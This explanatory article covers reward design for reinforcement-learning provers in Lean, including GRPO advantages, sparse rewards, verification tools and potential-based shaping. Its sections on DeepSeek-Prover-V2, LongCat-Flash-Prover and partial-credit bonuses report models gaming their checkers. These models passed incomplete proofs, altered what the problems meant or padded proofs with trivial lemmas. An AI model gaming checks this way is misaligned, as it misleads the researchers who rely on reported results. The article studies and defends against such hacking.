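# Reward design beyond pass or fail in reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving

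## How provers are trained on a pass-or-fail signal

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs as code that a computer can check. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Researchers now train language models, known as provers, to write these proofs, most often in Lean. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a theorem, the proof assistant checks the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

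A pass-or-fail signal removes the need for human grading, but it carries little information. A proof either compiles or does not, "with no partial credit" (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Almost every attempt at a hard theorem fails, and the signal does not distinguish attempts that came close from hopeless ones. Reward design tries to fix this by adding other signals or by changing which theorems the model practises on.

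### A short proof and its states

The following Lean code proves that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold.

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two propositions and a hypothesis `h` that `p ∧ q` ("p and q") holds, then gives the claim to prove after the colon. The three lines below it are the proof. Each contains one tactic, a command that transforms the current goals. At every point, Lean keeps a proof state, which consists of the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. The symbol `⊢` marks a goal.

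| Point in the proof | Open goals |
|---|---|
| Before any tactic | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p` |
| After `constructor` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q` and `h : p ∧ q ⊢ p` |
| After `exact h.2` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ p` |
| After `exact h.1` | none |

The tactic `constructor` splits the "and" into two subgoals, `q` and `p`, which are goals a tactic creates in order to prove the original one. The proof needs both. `exact h.2` closes `q` with the second half of the hypothesis, and `exact h.1` closes `p` with the first half. No goals are left, so the proof is complete.

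Tactics differ a great deal in how much they do. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) includes another three-tactic proof, found by its small prover, that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x. The first tactic moves everything to one side of the equation, the second multiplies out and cancels, and the third settles the remaining arithmetic using i² = −1. The right tactic can therefore replace a page of algebra, but the wrong one may produce an error or a state that is harder than before.

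Longer proofs rely on lemmas, which are auxiliary results stated separately. *Aleph prover* (2026), Logical Intelligence's account of its own system, reports an average of 18 lemmas and theorems and 924 lines of Lean per proof on a set of university competition problems. While a lemma is still unproved, its author can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then accepts the statement as if it were proved, with the warning "declaration uses `sorry`", so work on the rest can continue. In collections of training problems, each theorem also comes with `sorry` in place of its proof, and the prover's task is to replace `sorry` with a proof.

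Lean processes a proof script in two stages. The elaborator runs the tactics, fills in what the script leaves implicit, assembles a full proof in Lean's underlying logic and produces any error messages. The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks the assembled proof. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance ultimately depends on the kernel, so a faulty tactic does not endanger the result. However, the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement as written, and Lwin (2026) warns in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* that compilation alone does not show that a model has kept to the statement it was supposed to prove.

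### Searching tactic by tactic, or writing the whole proof

Some provers work one tactic at a time. The model reads the proof state and proposes several tactics, Lean runs each one, and the search program discards those that fail. The rest lead to new states, where the process repeats, forming a tree. At each state the prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must prove both subgoals if that tactic creates two. Many such systems use a critic, a learned model that estimates how promising a state is, to decide which branch to extend. NanoProof, one such system, samples six tactics at a time.

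Other provers write the entire script in one go, and Lean checks it at the end. This makes the amount of computation per attempt predictable, and the model can use whatever it has learned about planning an argument in ordinary language. But it writes each tactic without seeing what the earlier ones did, so, as Kripner and Straka describe, it has to work out the evolving proof state itself as well as choose the tactics. Tactic search avoids this problem, but its trees can become very large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, mention a search budget of more than two million for one such system, and they chose to train whole-proof models.

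The contrast is less clear in the most recent systems, where a general-purpose model drafts a proof, compiles it, reads the errors and revises, sometimes for days. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), some accepted proofs took up to 1,123 rounds in which the model summarised its failures and started again.

This difference determines where a designer can attach a reward. A tactic searcher passes through many checked states, and a designer could in principle reward any of them. A whole-proof model produces one long text with one verdict at the end, so a designer who wants to reward part of it must first find a way to judge that part on its own.

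### Benchmarks and pass@k

Three collections of problems recur throughout the literature.

- miniF2F has 488 problems, half of them reserved for testing, which *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes as drawn from high-school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad; the best result that Kripner and Straka cite is 99.6% on the test half, by Seed-Prover.
- ProofNet consists of undergraduate textbook exercises; the best score found is 47.3% with 32 attempts per theorem, for LongCat-Flash-Prover, but it comes second-hand from Wizwand's *theorem proving*, an aggregator's listing of mid-2026, and higher scores may well exist.
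- PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition; *Numina Fuse* (2026), citing the public leaderboard at the end of September 2026, lists five systems with 672 out of 672.

PutnamBench went from almost entirely unsolved to fully solved in about two years. When Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, announced it in July 2024, the methods his team had tried could solve only one of its 640 Lean problems between them. Much of the recent progress did not come from prover-specific rewards. Lwin solved all 672 problems with Claude Opus 5, and Moalla and colleagues solved 670 with GPT-5.5. Both teams used general-purpose models without training them further. Experiments on reward design mostly use much smaller models, and they are useful because they compare two ways of training the same model, however well it ends up performing.

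Successes are still scarce, but now on harder theorems. Moalla and colleagues also ran their system on 236 formalised conjectures that they had selected as open, and it settled eight.

The usual measure of success is pass@k, the share of theorems for which the proof assistant accepts at least one of k sampled proofs. It rises with k, sometimes even when k is already large. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that the open prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B goes from 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts to 92.2% with 8,192. A score therefore means little without its k, and even scores with the same k may not be comparable, because there is no standard definition of an attempt. Moalla and colleagues cite two systems with published pass@1 scores on PutnamBench, one of which allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan within the single attempt and the other 50 rounds of work. Cost also varies widely. Lwin's run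 averaged 4.72 US dollars per problem, whereas Logical Intelligence reports 73.98 dollars for the same perfect score.

### From verdict to training signal

The final reward is 1 if the checked proof establishes the given theorem and 0 otherwise. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, describes a binary signal on completed proofs as typical in theorem proving. Any other signal a designer adds is an auxiliary reward.

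A reward by itself does not tell the training program how to change the model. For that it needs a baseline: a success on a theorem that the model always proves is no news, and a success on one that it almost never proves is. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes the baseline from the model's own attempts. For each theorem it samples a group of G proofs, has the proof assistant check them all, and gives proof number i the advantage

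```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)
```

where R_i is the reward of that proof and std is the standard deviation within the group. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or fragment of code) in the proofs with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can profitably move any token's probability; Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% in either direction.

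Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With one success in a group of 32, the advantages are 5.57 and −0.18. The formula therefore gives a rare success a large weight, as long as the group contains one.

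The formula has two consequences. First, punishing failure more heavily has no effect. Zhang and colleagues give failed proofs a negative reward instead of zero, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages for any pair of rewards in which success gets the higher one. Second, all failures in a group get the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues show a failed proof that sin 2x = 7/25, given that sin(π/4 − x) = 3/5. It has the same four tactics as an accepted proof of the theorem and differs only in the facts supplied to the last one. Lean's error message identifies the tactic that failed and shows the goal it could not close. A pass-or-fail reward discards all of this, so the proof gets the same reward as a page of gibberish.

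### When every attempt fails

If all the proofs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations commonly add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All advantages are then zero, and the group yields no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the model. Some versions of GRPO include a penalty that still pulls the model back toward the original, but this carries no information about the theorem. The same thing happens when every proof succeeds, so theorems that are too easy or too hard provide no useful training signal.

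If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 that fail entirely | Groups of 32 that fail entirely | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 693 |
| 1 in 100 | 92.3% | 72.5% | 69 |
| 1 in 20 | 66.3% | 19.4% | 14 |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, only about one in 125 groups of eight proofs gives the model anything to learn from, so each useful group requires generating and checking roughly a thousand proofs. Even at 5%, two groups in three are wasted. The share is usually higher than the table shows, because a training set with an average success rate of 5% will contain some theorems that the model proves half the time and many that it never proves. For a given average, this spread can only increase the share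 of groups in which every proof fails.

Larger groups help, as the table shows, but when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a designer needs hundreds of attempts per theorem for an even chance of getting a signal. There are two other remedies.

One way to get a useful signal is to train only on theorems that the model sometimes proves. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each candidate theorem and ran reinforcement learning only on theorems with between 2 and 16 successes. If a theorem's true success rate is 2 in 32, the lower limit, all 32 attempts fail about 13% of the time, which is tolerable. Their pass-or-fail training raised pass@32 on miniF2F from 54.9% to 56.6% for one model and from 58.2% to 59.8% for another. Each gain is about four theorems out of 244, and they report no error bars, so the result shows at most that the pass-or-fail signal does some good. Expert iteration,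 which repeatedly samples proofs, keeps the accepted ones and trains on them, also depends on occasional successes. All such methods raise the question of whether training on theorems the model can sometimes prove enables it to prove new ones, or only makes it more reliable on those it could already have proved with more attempts. Comparing pass@k at small and large k, before and after training, is one way to find out.

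The other remedy is to enrich the reward so that failed proofs no longer all score the same. Suppose all four proofs in a group fail, and one receives 0.1 for closing a subgoal. Its advantage is 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73, the same as for a full proof in the earlier example. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny bonus in a group of failures to the strength of a real success, so keeping the bonus small does not limit its effect in the groups it was meant for. A gated bonus, which rewards only accepted proofs, avoids this problem but leaves a group without successes as uninformative as before. A signal meant to help with the hardest theorems therefore has to reward failed proofs, and the question is then whether a model can earn that reward without getting better at proving theorems.

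## Making the pass-or-fail check sound before adding to it

Training code commonly tests only that the script compiles and contains no `sorry`, which is a weaker test than whether the kernel accepts a complete proof of the given theorem. The difference rarely matters for proofs that people write in good faith, but it matters in reinforcement learning because training makes any accepted output more likely, including output that the checker accepts by mistake.

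The Lean Language Reference chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is sensible even if the model has no intent to deceive, because sampling many proofs and reinforcing the ones that pass amounts to a search for weaknesses in the checker.

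### Four checks

A designer has to make sure that the model proved the theorem it was given. The easiest way is to stop the model from writing the statement. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a host program keeps the statement and the rest of the file fixed and inserts only the model's tactics. If a model writes whole files, with its own lemmas and definitions, the statement it proved has to be compared with the original afterwards. The comparison has to cover the elaborated statement and the definitions behind it, because a definition added above the statement can change its meaning even if its text stays the same.

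The proof must also use only permitted axioms. The elaborator turns `sorry`, and any other unfinished part of a proof, into an axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on can expose a gap even if `sorry` never appears in the script. Lean has three standard axioms, and a checker can reject all others. This also excludes native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that bugs in the compilation step have led to "proofs" of false statements.

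The kernel then has to recheck the finished proof, because the software connecting a prover to Lean may skip some checks. Kripner and Straka discovered this with NanoProof, whose interface did not have the kernel check everything that individual tactics contributed. The interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs from their prover on the validation half of miniF2F. They repaired the interface and now also check every final proof directly in Lean.

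Time limits need the same care. Suppose all eight proofs in a GRPO group are correct, but one runs past the limit because the machine is busy. It gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1, so its advantage is −2.65 and theirs is 0.38. Training then strongly penalizes a correct proof, in a group that should have produced no update. Rerunning timed-out attempts helps. Discarding them is riskier, because training then does nothing to discourage slow, hopeless proofs. Lean can also limit a proof by counting memory allocations instead of seconds, so the verdict doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. The same limit should apply in both training and evaluation.

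Several tools bundle the checks on statements, axioms and proofs. The table draws on the Lean Language Reference and SafeVerify's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's axiom listing | Names every axiom behind a theorem | Whether the kernel really checked each stored result; whether the statement is the right one |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | The format of the stored files; the statement |
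| SafeVerify | Compares the statement with a reference copy, allows only the three standard axioms and replays the proof | Imported files |
| Comparator | Makes the same comparisons, but builds the untrusted code in a sandbox and replays an exported copy of the proof outside it | The sandbox, the kernel and the reference statement |

A January 2026 discussion on the Lean community's forum mentions newly found weaknesses that affect SafeVerify but not Comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool can also run a second, independently written kernel to guard against bugs in the official one. Some projects already use these tools to define success. *Magenta* (2026), a system that alternates between informal reasoning and Lean, uses SafeVerify to check its output against a fixed theorem, and the benchmark in Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts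 the solution.

Thorough checking takes longer. *comparator*, a documentation page from the AI company Axiom, describes the hosted version of the checker as slower than the company's usual check, and the page's example allows two minutes per request. However, a designer needs the slow check only for proofs that already compile, and few attempts at hard theorems do.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 incident

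In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained provers with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, mainly on a pass-or-fail reward, and evaluated both under Lean 4.9.0. A flaw outside the kernel let that version accept certain incomplete proofs without the usual warning about `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the flaw affects Lean versions before 4.20.0, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

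The smaller model learned to exploit the flaw. In the main text of their report, Ren and colleagues present the 7B model's solutions to 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had missed as an unexpected success and a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, write that the same report discloses that the 7B model exploited the flaw on this benchmark. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on tools for proof search, independently identified two of the published PutnamBench proofs as incomplete, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one of them on miniF2F. These counts do not establish how many of the 13 solutions were genuine.

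The 7B model beat the much larger 671B model on a single benchmark, PutnamBench, and only when it skipped written reasoning. That pattern was already reason to audit the result before crediting the model with a new skill. Without reasoning, the 7B model solved 23 problems in 1,024 attempts each, and the 671B model solved 16. With reasoning, the 7B model solved only 11, although on ProofNet reasoning raised its score from 24.7% to 29.6%.

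The model did produce incomplete proofs, but it is an inference that reinforcement learning taught it to do so. *LeanTree* (2025) offers this as a possible explanation of why the smaller model did better on these problems. Expert iteration could have had the same effect, since it keeps accepted proofs as training examples whether or not they are complete.

### Auditing a tree search

Vamshi and Yang's August 2026 study measured how much such proofs can distort a result. They used rewards only to steer a test-time search with three existing provers, and trained no models. The study therefore applies directly to searching and scoring with a weak check, but only indirectly to training with one.

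The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends a promising branch of a tree and updates its estimates from the outcome. Each node is a step of a proof plan in ordinary English. One model plays three roles: a decomposer that proposes the next step, a generator that writes complete Lean proofs following the plan, and a critic that rates the step. Each round has four stages.

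1. Starting from the theorem, the search moves down the tree, at each level choosing the node n with the highest value of

```
Q(n) + √2 · √( ln N(parent of n) / N(n) )
```

   where Q is the node's average reward so far and N is its number of visits. The second term favours nodes that the search has rarely tried.

2. The decomposer proposes four possible next steps. Its sampling temperature, which controls how varied its proposals are, starts at 0.7 and falls with depth and with each round.

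3. Each step receives the sum of two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The critic reward is the average of five ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, divided by 100. The compiler reward is the share of S complete proofs that compile without `sorry`.

4. The program adds the total to the record of every node on the path.

Lean's error messages never reach the generator. With four rounds and four steps per round, the budget is 16 × S proofs per theorem, or 32 when S = 2.

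On miniF2F, the search beat plain sampling by 1.5 to 1.9 points at a budget of 32, averaged over five runs. At a budget of 256, it reached 87.1% with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, compared with 84.7% for plain sampling, and 82.6% with the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, compared with 78.2%. On two physics benchmarks, it gained 1.5 to 2.4 points at a budget of 16. The reward ablation removed the compiler reward, so only the critic guided the search.

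| Prover and budget | Plain sampling | Search with critic reward only | Search with both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek, 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Goedel, 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Goedel, 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

With the critic alone, the search did slightly worse than no search, so the gain depended on the compiler reward. Vamshi and Yang report no run with the compiler reward alone, so it is unclear how much the critic adds. The choice of critic did matter. With Goedel as generator, using DeepSeek as the critic raised the score from 84.2% to 86.1%, while a third prover, Kimina, lowered it to 82.7%. Feeding the rewards back also helped. Using the whole budget on a single round of 16 steps gave only 82.1%, and keeping the temperature fixed lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.5 points across the three provers.

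These gains mean little if the compiler accepts incomplete proofs, so Vamshi and Yang had Lean list the axioms behind every compiled proof, for all three provers and all four benchmarks. They removed any proof that depended on the axiom that stands for unfinished work. When one of these proofs also contained a construction already linked to the flaw, they deleted the construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. The audit removed proofs only from DeepSeek's PutnamBench results, where each entry comes from a single run over 659 problems.

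| Method and budget | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Before the audit, raising the budget for plain sampling from 32 to 128 seems to gain five problems, but after it the gain is one. Tree search still leads at the larger budget, by 15 problems instead of 26.

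Vamshi and Yang do not blame tree search for its higher number of removals. At a budget of 128, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from plain sampling and 43% from tree search, which supports their view. Tree search apparently found more proofs that passed the audit as well as more that failed it. However, they audited the proofs only after the search. During the search, incomplete proofs earned the full compiler reward, so the selection formula sent more visits to the branches that produced them. A run with the audit included in the reward would show whether this affected the results.

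Their experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the flaw. Upgrading removes it but can make new results harder to compare with earlier ones. Vamshi and Yang cite a measurement by Gu and colleagues in which the same prover scored 90% on miniF2F with one version of Lean's mathematical library and 80% with a later one.

### Cheating during a training run

The clearest evidence from training comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), a report on a 560-billion-parameter model. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs on the training set jumped. The check required the code to compile and the target theorem to keep its wording, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The team found nine kinds of cheating. Some changed what the problem meant, and others introduced unproved assumptions or kept Lean from checking the relevant code.

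The team added a program that parses the original problem and the submitted proof and compares their structure. It then resumed training from step 80 with the stricter reward and tested a model from each run on 1,024 training problems. The cheating model, from step 100, passed the old checks on 97.6% of them but the new one on only 27.9%. The model trained with the repaired reward, from step 96, passed the old checks on 68.6% and the new one on 48.7%, so it produced many more valid proofs despite a far lower apparent success rate.

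The repair did not fully end the problem. The new check still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs from the retrained model that passed the old checks. Some of these may be left over from the first 80 steps, and others may be harmless proofs that the parser wrongly flagged. A parser that looks for known kinds of cheating can also miss new kinds, which is a reason to compare the elaborated statements and replay the proof as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the training reward, not only in the final evaluation.

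### What an accepted proof then guarantees

With these checks in place, a reward of 1 means that the kernel accepted a complete proof of the given formal statement from permitted axioms. This still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code and the checking software. It also doesn't establish that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated detectors over about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks, with some problems in more than one version, and found 398 defects that Lean could certify. Some theorems had contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows, so a prover can earn a valid reward on them without doing any of the intended mathematics. Designers therefore need to screen the training statements separately.

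A sound check also does not improve the rewards that a designer adds to it. In Vamshi and Yang's search, a step that the critic rates at 100 gets a total reward of 1 even if every proof built on it fails, the same total as a step rated at 0 whose proofs all compile. Auditing the compiled proofs more strictly would not change the critic's ratings or their weight in the sum.

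## Testing whether an added reward changes what the prover should do

A training reward can be safe in two senses. Soundness means that the system never records a false theorem as proved. Incentive safety means that training still gives the highest reward to the policy that proves the most. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses what to write next. The kernel ensures soundness, given the surrounding checks on statements and axioms, but it cannot ensure incentive safety because it does not check whether a valid step helps.

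The following attempt at a hard theorem shows the difference. `difficult_claim` stands for any statement the model cannot prove, and each `have` line states and proves a small lemma inside the proof.

```lean
theorem hard (n : ℕ) : difficult_claim n := by
  have h1 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
  have h2 : 2 + 2 = 4 := by norm_num
  have h3 : 3 + 3 = 6 := by norm_num
  sorry
```

All three lemmas are true, and the kernel would accept each one. If a designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every proved lemma, this attempt receives 0.3, and a longer list would receive more without helping to prove the theorem. Stricter checking would not help, because there is no false step to catch. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, likewise count a tactic without errors as a verified step even if it does not help close the proof.

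A policy's average final reward is its success rate, so maximising one maximises the other. When adding an auxiliary reward, the designer has to work out whether it changes which policy gets the highest average reward, and how much that could lower the success rate.

### Rewards that cancel over a whole proof

Early experiments with added rewards often went wrong. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures to rewards that lacked a particular form. In their form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each step from s to s′ by the change:

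```
F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The usual derivation of GRPO sets it to 1, meaning no discounting, and the rest of this section does the same unless it says otherwise. A loop then earns nothing, because the potential ends where it began. Over a whole attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

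```
[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)
```

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for every sample for one theorem, because they all start in the same state.

For example, suppose the potential for the `swap_and` proof from the first section is the estimated chance that the attempt will succeed, which is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after `constructor` and 0.9 after the first subgoal is closed. In the failed attempt below, the second tactic uses the wrong half of the hypothesis, and Lean stops with an error.

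| Attempt | Tactic | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | `constructor` | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Accepted | `exact h.2` | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Accepted | `exact h.1` | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Failed | `constructor` | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Failed | `exact h.1` | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The added rewards sum to −0.3 in both attempts. With the final reward included, the total is 0.7 for the accepted proof and −0.3 for the failed one, so the difference is still 1. In a GRPO group with one success and three failures, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the added rewards. If all four attempts fail, each receives −0.3, and the group still produces no gradient.

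Potential-based shaping therefore leaves whole-proof advantages unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal. A bonus that systematically changes whole-proof advantages changes the objective, so training no longer maximises the success rate alone. The best policy may still be the same, but the designer needs a separate argument to show that.

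### The potential at the end of an attempt

The cancellation fails if the final potential is not zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a starting potential of zero, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ. The state with no true reward therefore earns more whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

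A proof attempt can end because Lean accepts the proof, a tactic fails, the script reaches its length limit or the search runs out of budget. Suppose the potential is the share of subgoals closed so far, and an attempt stops with half of them closed. If the training code leaves the potential at 0.5, the failed attempt keeps a shaping reward of 0.5 minus its starting potential. The designer has then added partial credit, even if the reward is called shaping. Grześ explains that any state where an attempt stops counts as an end state for that attempt and needs a potential of zero there, even if other attempts continue past it.

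Setting the potential to zero subtracts the added reward that the attempt has accumulated, so the last tactic of the accepted proof in the table has an added reward of −0.9. The final reward of 1 is larger than this deduction.

### Crediting individual tactics

Shaping can still help if training gives each tactic its own credit. GRPO with a reward only at the end doesn't do this. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the critical step and filler receive identical credit. In the failed attempt above, `constructor` gets the same blame as the tactic that caused the error.

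One alternative is to credit each tactic with all the reward that follows it, including its own. The later potentials cancel again, leaving R − Φ(s), where R is the final reward and s is the state before the tactic. In the accepted proof, the three tactics get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. In the failed one, `constructor` gets −0.3 and the wrong tactic gets −0.6. If the estimates are right, attempts that begin with `constructor` succeed 60% of the time, so its average credit is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30, and training reinforces it on balance.

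This method preserves the objective even if the potential is inaccurate. The amount subtracted depends only on the state before the tactic, not on the tactic chosen, so it acts as a baseline. It changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for learners that store an estimated value for every action in every state. Such a learner makes the same updates whether the potential is used for shaping or added to its initial estimates, so the potential can speed up or slow down learning. GRPO stores no such values, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

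A designer could instead credit each tactic only with its own change in potential. `constructor` would then get +0.3 even in the failed attempt, so the model would get a training signal even when every proof in a group fails. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, where the potential rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The first token gets a credit of +1 and the second −1. Spreading the total of zero over the whole text would leave the model unchanged, but token-level credit makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. When the final rewards in a group are equal, such an update need not raise the success rate. If the potential overrates states that look promising but don't lead to a proof, training will steer the model toward them.

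Several recent methods use the idea of shaping without its guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) trains agents on tasks with many turns. It estimates potentials from group statistics and turns their one-step differences into advantages, whereas the classical result assumes that the potentials are fixed and that their differences are added to the reward. Kim and Yun interpret their tactic rewards as approximate shaping and explicitly claim no formal guarantee.

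### How much success a bonus can cost

Most bonuses that designers propose do not cancel, but their damage can be limited. Let p* be the best success rate any policy can achieve, and p the success rate of the policy with the highest combined reward.

Take first an additive bonus, which pays between 0 and λ on every attempt, whether or not the proof succeeds. The best prover earns at least p*, even if it never receives a bonus. The policy with the highest combined reward earns at least as much, and at most λ of its reward comes from the bonus. Therefore

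```
p ≥ p* − λ
```

A gated bonus instead pays between 1 and 1 + λ for an accepted proof and nothing for a failed one. The policy with the highest reward then earns at most (1 + λ)p, and this must be at least the p* that the best prover earns. Therefore

```
p ≥ p* / (1 + λ)
```

The table gives both lower limits for λ = 0.2.

| Best achievable success rate | Lower limit with additive bonus | Lower limit with gated bonus |
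|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 4.2% |

The limits are close for easy theorems and far apart for hard ones. At 5%, the additive formula gives a negative number, so the policy that maximizes reward might prove nothing. With a gated bonus that is impossible, because a policy that never succeeds gets no reward. The same reasoning applies to penalties on accepted proofs. If a length penalty never reduces the reward for an accepted proof below 0.8, the policy that maximizes reward has a success rate of at least 0.8p*.

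These are worst cases, in which the best prover earns no bonus and a weaker policy earns the maximum. A milder case can also reverse the ranking. Suppose failed proofs earn partial credit from 0 to 1, multiplied by λ = 0.2. Policy A succeeds 30% of the time, and its failures earn an average partial credit of 0.2. Policy B succeeds 20% of the time, and its failures average 0.9.

```
A: 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.328
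B: 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.344
```

B earns more, although it proves a third fewer theorems. It can do this without cheating in the usual sense. B may write tidy, plausible proofs that close most subgoals but miss the hard one, while A tries riskier ideas that either work or fail completely. The reward ranks these two policies correctly as long as λ is below about 0.17.

A gated bonus can also favour a policy that never proves the hard theorems. Suppose a training set has one easy theorem and one hard one. Policy A proves the easy theorem every time without earning the bonus, and the hard one 10% of the time. Policy B earns the full bonus on the easy theorem every time and never proves the hard one. With λ = 0.2, A's average reward is 0.55 and B's is 0.60, although B's average success rate is 50% and A's is 55%. B's rate is still above the lower limit of 45.8%, so checking the average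 against that limit would not reveal the problem. A model that could adjust its behaviour separately for each theorem would avoid this trade-off, but a single network with shared parameters may not be able to, so success rates need to be reported by difficulty.

### Why a smaller weight does not remove the conflict

Reducing λ limits the loss but does not ensure that the two rewards rank policies the same way. At λ = 0.01, policy A from the reversal example correctly earns more than B. But a policy with A's partial credit and a 20.5% success rate earns 0.2066, less than the 0.2072 that B earns with a 20% success rate. As long as policies can differ by tiny amounts in success rate and large amounts in partial credit, some pair will be ranked in the wrong order.

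*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this problem in general terms. It calls two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average of one reward while lowering the average of the other. Otherwise they are unhackable. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a different set of rooms never raises it while lowering the true reward. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

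The robot chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, so it has only eight policies. The paper's first theorem covers much larger sets, which contain some policy and every small variation of it. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also include all small variations.

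The theorem is easiest to see for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose two rewards never conflict, and take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Mixing these two policies by coin toss can give any value between the best and the worst, depending on the coin's weighting. Any other policy therefore matches the value of some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If these two mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which would be a conflict. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, and since this holds for every policy, both rewards put all policies in the same order.

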